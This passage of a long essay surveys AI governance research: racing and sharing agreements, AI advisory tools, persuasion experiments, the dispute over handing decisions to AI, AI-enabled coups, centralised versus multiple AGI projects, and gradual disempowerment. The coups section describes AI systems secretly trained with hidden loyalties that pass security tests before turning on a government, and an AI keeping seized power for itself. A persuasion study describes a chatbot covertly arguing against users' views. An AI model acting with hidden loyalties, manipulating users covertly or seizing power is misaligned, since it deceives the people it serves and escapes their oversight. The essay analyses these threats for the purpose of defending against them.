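Both countries gain by agreeing in advance. The weaker one would prefer the race only if its guaranteed share were below 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2. The exact numbers depend on the square root, but anyone with diminishing returns prefers a certain 20% to a 20% chance of everything.

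As with an equal split, the winner has no selfish reason to share afterwards. The deal becomes impossible even before the race is won, once the stronger country's chance of winning passes about 89%, because it would then rather race than accept an 80% share. It might still offer the weaker country a smaller share, but with a 99% chance of winning, it would give up at most about 2%.

A country without diminishing returns would value a guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of everything equally. It would still prefer the deal if racing were dangerous. If the race had a 10% chance of ruining both countries, the weaker country's gamble would be worth only 0.9 × 20% = 18%.

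The winner would still have to keep its promise. If the countries want AI to enforce the deal, they may need to sign it before AI can do so.

The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop any small group from taking complete control of the government. Once it is clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose the rules and will be better able to do so.

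### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the transition. They would still like a few people to become experts in both, since these technologies could affect other problems.

People who think takeover risk matters more than everything else can accept these points and still object. Many of them consider the danger extreme. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. If AI takes over, a deal between countries is worthless, so a 50% chance of takeover halves the expected benefit of working on one, and a 95% chance reduces it to a twentieth.

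Halving the benefit isn't enough to settle what people should work on, because MacAskill and Trammell's guesses about how neglected the problems are differ by much more than a factor of two. Someone could reply that alignment has a deadline and that a society with aligned AI could repair many other mistakes. That is a good reason for a skilled alignment researcher to stay in the field, but a much weaker reason for a space lawyer to join it, since they may have little to offer.

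Alignment researchers have also pointed out that choosing good aims for AI is useless unless developers know how to give it those aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree but reply that the choice can still be important. They add that legal rights might give AI systems less reason to seize power but also restrict the methods researchers can use to align them.

### Building useful tools sooner

People who plan to rely on AI can still influence when its help becomes available. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that researchers should speed up the most useful applications instead of waiting for companies to build them. They divide these applications into tools for understanding what is happening, tools for coordinating, and tools for addressing particular dangers, such as systems that detect new pathogens or automate alignment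 research.

They expect companies to build profitable tools fairly soon, but think deliberate effort could bring others many months or even years earlier. Even a short speedup could matter. Suppose AI that can design dangerous viruses arrives in March and AI that can detect outbreaks early arrives in June. If the detector arrived four months sooner, it would be ready before the danger appeared.

Four kinds of tool show how this could work.

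- **Forecasting.** A public service could run the best forecasting models and publish probabilities for important events. Officials could also compare the likely results of different policies. If two rivals trusted the same forecasts, they might agree sooner about where a race would lead.
- **Fact-checking.** Software could collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and compare them with what happened. Forethought's list of concrete projects suggests starting with well-known pundits. It expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives, because people are less likely to mislead others if they know that their record will be visible.
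- **Negotiation.** Each side could privately tell an AI system what it would accept, and the system could search for an agreement that suits both. Ten issues with five options each allow nearly ten million possible agreements (5¹⁰), far more than diplomats could examine.
- **Confidential verification.** An AI inspector could examine secret records, report only whether a country had kept to a treaty, and then delete what it had seen.

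A country might be more willing to admit an AI inspector than a human one who could remember its secrets. But each side would have to check that the other had not hidden a way to make the inspector lie or leak. Testing software for this may be easier than trusting a rival, but it is still an unsolved problem.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up the development of such tools by collecting training data, designing performance tests and persuading companies to set aside computing power. Better interfaces and privacy protections could help people start using the tools as soon as they work. In 2025, the two researchers thought that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this area, and that more than half might eventually do so.

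They acknowledge that the tools could do harm. A small group could use better coordination to take power, and software that makes promises binding could also make threats more credible. Another worry is that useful applications would speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answer that some applications, such as negotiation tools, have little to do with the main sources of AI progress. This is less true of tools that automate safety research, since many of the same skills help researchers build more capable systems.

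### Automating strategic research

Macrostrategy is research on large questions about humanity's future, such as which new technologies will be dangerous or what institutions digital minds would need. Forethought does this research and would like AI to take over much of it. In its list of projects, Forethought estimates that having capable AI strategists even three to six months earlier could be a huge benefit.

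Besides improving the models, researchers could prepare for this by training people to manage AI strategists, building a system for AI researchers to review and extend each other's work, and reserving computing power before demand rises. Forethought suggests planning for 100 times the present output and being willing to spend far more than $100 million on running the models. Decision-makers would also need to be ready to consider the results.

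The main difficulty is that strategic questions rarely come with correct answers. Developers can reward a model for solving an equation, but they have more trouble telling whether it has found the best plan for governing AI. Human judges may prefer an argument because it flatters them or avoids an unpopular conclusion. Oesterheld and colleagues asked thoughtful people to rate a collection of philosophical and strategic arguments. Forethought cites this collection and estimates that training would probably require dozens of times more ratings. Graduate students could provide some of these, but they may share the same blind spots.

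In Epoch AI's tests of real research work, models accepted their first attempt and missed important findings, which suggests that judging the quality of work is still a serious weakness in late 2026. A model could write 100 times as many strategy papers without producing 100 times as much useful strategy. People would then need a way to find the few good papers, which requires the same judgment that is difficult to train.

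### Will governments use the help?

AI advice is useful only if the people making decisions can get it and are willing to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public, because of procurement rules and concerns about confidential data.

They suggest that governments revise or waive some of these rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff. Developers could also show that their systems are secure enough for sensitive work. If officials wait until an emergency, they may have to choose between unfamiliar software and advisers who can't keep up.

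Access to AI advice won't be enough, because a leader who dislikes what the AI recommends might ignore it or look for a more agreeable system. Leaders can already get impartial expert advice, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that using AI earlier will build trust, but leaders can also learn from experience how to get the answer they want.

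Wider use of AI inside government could also strengthen officials who want to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour making superintelligent advice available to many people, while restricting dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. If only company executives or the leaders of one country have such advice, everyone else will find it harder to hold them accountable.

### Evidence on forecasting

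Forecasting is one of the easier kinds of judgement to check. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a useful system has to average below that over many questions.

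MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast better than the best people, and hope that a strong record would lead people to trust it on more controversial questions. They don't test present systems. Even a very good score on forecasting events a few months away would be limited evidence about superintelligence, because the most important forecasts may concern situations with no close precedent. It might also be too late to act on those forecasts by the time anyone could score them.

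### Evidence on persuasion

Researchers have tested persuasion much more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

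| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent eight hours using a coaching tool that included the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

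AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short replies at human speed. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If AI persuades people by making many claims, whether or not they are accurate, then finding an AI adviser convincing is poor evidence that it is right.

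In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

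Other experiments find strong effects when people agree to a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two surveys, with 19,145 participants, in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Hidden persuasion had much less effect during ordinary chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.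 These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli likewise finds no real-world sign of the persuasive power that experiments suggest. These findings are reassuring about mass manipulation, although a one-point shift could decide a close vote if most voters used the same chatbot. They are less reassuring about political leaders who use AI advisers, because a minister who asks for the case for a policy has chosen the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive.

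### Trusting AI too much or too little

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that persuasive AI could lead people to believe too much of what it tells them, but also that people could react by refusing to believe any of it. People already distrust images more because they know about deepfakes, and they might similarly dismiss good arguments from AI because it can argue for anything. During an intelligence explosion, this could lead them to ignore a discovery that should change their plans.

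Some persuasion improves people's beliefs. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful, but if an AI makes 37 claims in a short conversation, few people can inspect them all.

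Advice can also become less reliable by adapting to the user. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans put the same political questions to ChatGPT with its memory on and off, in the last days before the midterm elections. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, so the bias came mostly from what it emphasised. The result is preliminary and the effect is small, but an adviser that gives each side slightly different facts would be a poor basis for agreement.

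How much people should trust an AI's answer depends on whether they can check it. They can test a battery that an AI proposes, but they may have no independent way to test AI research that concludes an even more powerful AI is safe. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei warned against relying too heavily on such research because the systems producing it may not be trustworthy. Leaving alignment to AI therefore requires some trust in systems that nobody has yet shown to be aligned.

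### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Asking aligned AI to solve a problem could mean taking its advice or letting it decide. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about this difference. The dispute began with an Axios report, Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). According to people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

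Supporters compare letting AI make decisions to letting cars drive themselves. They argue that if evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and that refusing to let AI prevent other deaths may likewise be irrational or even unethical. Mills quotes Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" when lives or safety depend on a decision. But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI.

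Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that curing cancer in return for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reported.

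Amodei answered the same day in a long post, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to govern themselves. He added that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro found that Axios stood by its report.

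Amodei also dismissed some rivals' language about human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since their companies were automating the same kinds of work. He and his critics publicly agree that AI should not govern, but they have not explained how to distinguish governing from performing a task. For example, an AI system that allocates hospital beds is performing a task, but it also decides which patients get treatment first.

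People could also keep the formal right to decide and still lose control. For example, a parliament could vote on every proposal from an AI adviser without understanding any of them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

AI research is the hardest case for Amodei's distinction, because automating it could determine how much control people keep over everything else. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much autonomy would be too much. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code added in September and that each new version directly speeds up work on the next.

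## Who should control the most powerful AI systems?

If people keep the final say over AI, some will have much more say than others. Whoever builds an AI system decides whose instructions it follows, which ones it refuses and who may change those rules. These are ordinary product decisions for a chatbot, but for a superintelligence they could determine who governs.

### How an AI project could become a world government

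Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

1. The project's leaders learn how to align their AI and must then choose what to align it with. The obvious choice is to give their own board the last word, including over any change to the AI's constitution.
2. An intelligence explosion turns the AGI into superintelligence before anyone else catches up.
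3. The leaders can then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or stop rivals from developing superintelligence of their own.

They could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to elected politicians, but nobody could make them.

This requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether it would be. They think a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless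 favour a coalition, so a lot would depend on its internal rules.

### AI-enabled coups

Seizing power in a single country would be much easier. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, which might let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The paper identifies three risk factors.

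| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one person | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader | Rules that make AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups; several independent suppliers of military AI |
| Hidden loyalties | The head of an AI project secretly trains systems to serve them, and military robots pass every security test before turning on the government | Audits for hidden loyalties; security that limits even senior executives' access to models |
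| Exclusive access | A few officials or executives keep superhuman skill in strategy, hacking or weapons design to themselves until they are strong enough to take over | Sharing advanced systems with several independent groups; closer government oversight of AI projects |

The limits on access matter because a rule against helping with coups does little good if an executive can retrain the model without it. Audits may miss a lot. In the experiment that Tillman described, a model picked up a tendency to cheat from training text that contained no cheating, and someone might be able to plant a loyalty that is just as hard to notice.

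A human coup might also end in an AI takeover. As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out, the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. An AI system with its own aims could then keep power for itself. People who worry only about AI takeover therefore have a reason to support safeguards against coups too.

### One project or several?

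Exclusive access is easiest to keep when only one group has advanced AI. But competition between groups leaves less time for safety, so some people favor merging the groups' projects. The table compares the main options.

| | Racing | Safety | Risk of autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies under regulation | Strong pressure to hurry, which regulation could reduce | Less time for caution, but companies may compete on safety and expose each other's failures | Lowest, if no company pulls far ahead |
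| One national project | Ends racing at home but may intensify it abroad | Better funding for security, but a more attractive target for thieves | Highest |
| A coalition of democracies | Pooled resources could bring a larger lead and time to pause, but China might race | More time for caution, but slower decisions and more places to steal from | Lower than for one country, since each member will demand checks on the others |
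| A global project | Could end the race with China | Most time for caution, unless vetoes prevent decisions | Most legitimate, but gives authoritarian governments a share of control |

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson show that it is hard to predict how merging Western projects would affect the race with China. Combining American companies' computing power could increase the US lead and let the US slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. American leaders would also find it politically difficult to pause if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

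It is clearer that centralisation would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to discover a hidden loyalty in its models, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. Hadshar and Davidson therefore guess that centralising Western development would be bad overall, though they are very uncertain. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that several projects could remove much of the danger.

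MacAskill leans the other way, and tentatively considers a coalition of democracies the best feasible option. The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without a merger. If several companies would otherwise stay close together, merging them concentrates power unnecessarily, but if one would pull far ahead anyway, control by several governments is much better than control by its chief executive.

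MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that adding authoritarian countries to the coalition would bring little extra moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from 100 million to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only 80. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The first argument seems weak, because voters in a few rich democracies may share many of the same moral mistakes. Excluding the other billions is also unjust to them, whatever it does for moral diversity.

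### Intelsat

MacAskill's model for a coalition is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own network, which would mainly have served the busy routes between America and Europe. The US government preferred a global network that would also give it influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global network with other nations. The United States had the money and technology to build it alone, and its allies had put little pressure on it to share.

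In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested in the satellite network and paid to use it. In return, they received service, a share of the profits and free access to technical information. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

Votes depended on usage, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%. Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the US share could never fall below 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

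Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with the support of just those three allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

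Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Talks on definitive agreements began that year, as the interim agreements required, and the new rules took effect in 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes regardless of usage, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and allowed separate regional systems under certain conditions. Those systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

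MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a country with a commanding lead can gain by sharing a strategically important technology. They also discuss how AGI differs from satellites. AGI would be far more useful to armies, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research, while private companies lead in AI. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML are essential to chip production. This gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations.

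The Intelsat analogy is weakest on the promise to renegotiate. In 1964 all sides expected America's technological lead to shrink, so the United States gave up long-term influence that it would probably have lost anyway. In an intelligence explosion, the lead might grow so large that nobody could make the leading country keep its promise. The United States also couldn't have used communications satellites to overpower Intelsat's other members.

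### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by MacAskill. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

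The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority could make most decisions, so the United States would usually get its way. Choosing the AI's fundamental aims, deploying it or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

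The requirement for six founders may be the more important one, because the United States might be able to reach two-thirds alone. Companies and individuals could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of these countries would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

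This answers Hadshar and Davidson's worry better than written rules alone, since allies could act without American permission. But American soldiers could seize the data centres on American soil, and a model already running there might be usable without further approval. The treaty would also give members up to five years after AGI to agree definitive rules, which could be far too late in a fast intelligence explosion. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and published it partly in case political opinion suddenly changes.

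In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, MacAskill suggests that US allies build more data centres and factories for the most advanced chips, so that the US would need their cooperation early in an intelligence explosion.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that new international bodies might take too long to set up. He would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders everywhere would defend this arrangement to protect their investments, and that countries with a stake in the leading company would have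 less reason to race against it.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something equally and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for a project they owned equally would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. Equal ownership by a tenth of the world's people would give 0.90, so a project owned by a broad coalition might be about as equal as global stock ownership.

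This comparison is about ownership more than control. Bostrom gives an example in which shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and suggests founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. If these made up 1% of all shares and the rest had one vote each, their owners would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widespread too, but the companies' founders would have to accept that.

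In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a commenter who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments should be wary of confiscating gains made under the existing rules, but could still tax very large fortunes more heavily. He added that the model gives both the company and its government a veto, whereas a national project would need only the government's approval.

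### Empowering responsible people

The character of the people in charge matters under any of these arrangements. MacAskill recommends "empowering responsible actors", which means helping people who are cooperative, humble, competent and emotionally stable, and who don't want power for themselves. Researchers can do this by choosing where to work, investors by choosing which companies to fund, and journalists by exposing bad behaviour. More responsible leaders would probably handle many problems better, from bioweapons to the treatment of digital minds.

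This reasoning leads back to MacAskill's uncomfortable point that correlation between decisions gives some reason to concentrate power. Suppose five decisions all have to go right. If five people each make one of them independently and are each right 60% of the time, all five decisions will be right only about 8% of the time. A single ruler who gets everything right 40% of the time and everything wrong otherwise is about five times as likely to succeed, despite being worse at each decision.

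MacAskill does not think people should use this to justify seeking power. Someone who tries to benefit everyone will usually find more allies than someone who tries to take a larger share. MacAskill also thinks people should often act as if they were behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they would all prefer cooperation. Anyone who concludes that they are the most responsible person available should distrust that conclusion and doubt that they would stay responsible after gaining power. He and Moorhouse argue that the possibility of moral convergence is a further reason for restraint.

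The result also depends on the assumption that a ruler who gets one decision right gets them all right. But a leader who handled AI safety brilliantly might never think about digital minds. If the ruler's five decisions were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

MacAskill accepts that seeking influence is sometimes right, since abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building theirs. He prefers methods that favour people with good arguments, such as public debate, and systems that spread power widely.

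### Checks on government use of AI

Giving an elected government control of powerful AI carries its own risks, because governments have powers that no company has. Torges argues in Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that existing checks on military, intelligence, surveillance and police work are weak, and that AI could weaken them further. Contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, so the companies can't see how agencies use their models. Legislators often lack access and expertise. Officials and soldiers can now refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly, but that check would disappear if AI replaced them.

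Torges proposes laws on how governments may use AI, oversight by other branches of government, model specs for government systems, and support for civil society. A model spec could, for example, require a police system to refuse orders that a court has blocked. The spec's designers would have to decide how the system should find out about court rulings and who could overrule it in an emergency.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a company can act as a check on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

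Courts reached different conclusions about this. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

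The government's concern is reasonable up to a point, because a supplier that can change how a military model behaves could also give it a hidden loyalty. But a company needs much the same ability to make a model refuse to help with a coup. If the government can exclude companies that insist on limits, buying AI from several suppliers offers less protection, since all of them may have accepted its terms. The California ruling protects a company's right to object in public but doesn't settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, so Congress would still need to pass the kind of law Torges suggests.

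### Early access to new models

The US government has also gained influence over models that companies build for the public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

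Early access could help prevent a coup by a company's leaders, because government experts might discover a hidden loyalty before a model was widely used. It would help less if the leaders used the model internally first. Early access could also give the executive branch up to a month with capabilities that its political opponents don't have, so other branches would need to oversee how officials use them. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials treat companies equally.

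These events support MacAskill and Hadshar's view that a government can restrain a private project, but they are less encouraging for Bostrom's plan. The US government pressured a leading company through military procurement and export controls without nationalising anything, and a promise not to nationalise would not have prevented either form of pressure.

### A coalition of researchers

The people who build AI could also refuse to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an informal union of machine-learning researchers who pledge to act together if a developer crosses a few basic red lines. Members might boycott a company or set conditions for working on a government project. Each would pledge individually, which could help avoid problems with competition law. The threat alone might be enough to change a company's behaviour, since researchers are hard to replace.

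The "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many employees of AI companies were willing to take a public position together. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and members would have to agree on when someone had crossed a line. The Pentagon dispute might have divided them, because some would have seen it as a government demanding unlimited use of AI, and others as a company trying to set military policy.

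MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to lose much or most of their leverage once AI can do all of their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so if researchers take several years to organise a coalition, there may be little work left that AI couldn't do if they refused.

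## What happens to people's income and influence when their labour is not needed?

Like AI researchers, many other people have influence because others need their work. Nurses can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and governments collect much of their revenue from people with jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work. If AI did the work instead, people could lose their influence without a coup or an AI takeover, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

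Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may give people more influence over society than deliberate acts such as voting or boycotting a company. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most companies have to sell things that workers want to buy. Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

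The same reasoning applies to culture. An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it usually dies out with them. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter what it did to people.

### From lost wages to weaker votes

One path from automation to a weaker democracy would run as follows.

1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs.
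2. Wages become a smaller share of national income. Governments collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies.
3. Education no longer pays for itself through a more productive workforce, so governments have less reason to fund it.
4. Governments automate their offices, police and armies to keep up with rival countries. Fewer officials and soldiers remain who could refuse an order.
5. Elections continue, but a government loses less by ignoring voters or restricting their rights, and AI companies have more money for lobbying.
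6. Many people now live on government payments. They once had economic power over the state, and the state now has economic power over them.

Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from workers, and a general strike halves what they pay. The government loses 40% of its revenue. If workers provided only 4%, the same strike would cost it 2%.

The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because retired people do little paid work and politicians in most democracies still compete for their votes. But most workers expect to retire one day, and retired people's votes count because officials and soldiers respect election results. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have often extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. This history is better evidence about how people gained their rights than about whether they would lose them if states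 no longer needed them.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the effects of AGI to the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run. The economist Paul Krugman calls this theory "familiar though controversial". Drago and Laine are concerned with how governments treat their citizens. A government that lives on oil revenue has little reason to invest in its people, and they expect that AGI will leave other governments and companies with little reason to do so either.

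Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was a democracy for decades before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada also stayed democratic through their resource booms, and that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

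These cases show that a democracy can survive a large new source of revenue, especially if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. They are less reassuring about AGI, because Norway still needs its people to work in its hospitals, serve in its army and pay taxes on their wages. Oil reduced the government's need for taxpayers, but AGI and robots could also replace the nurses and soldiers.

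### When income goes to the owners of machines

Capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other assets used in production, has usually made workers more valuable, because someone has to operate the machines. As owners buy more machines, each extra one adds less and workers become scarcer relative to machines, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow across generations even so, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

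In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the US economy. But if robots and AI could do everything workers do, an extra robot would no longer need a worker to be useful. Owners could keep adding robots without driving up wages, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

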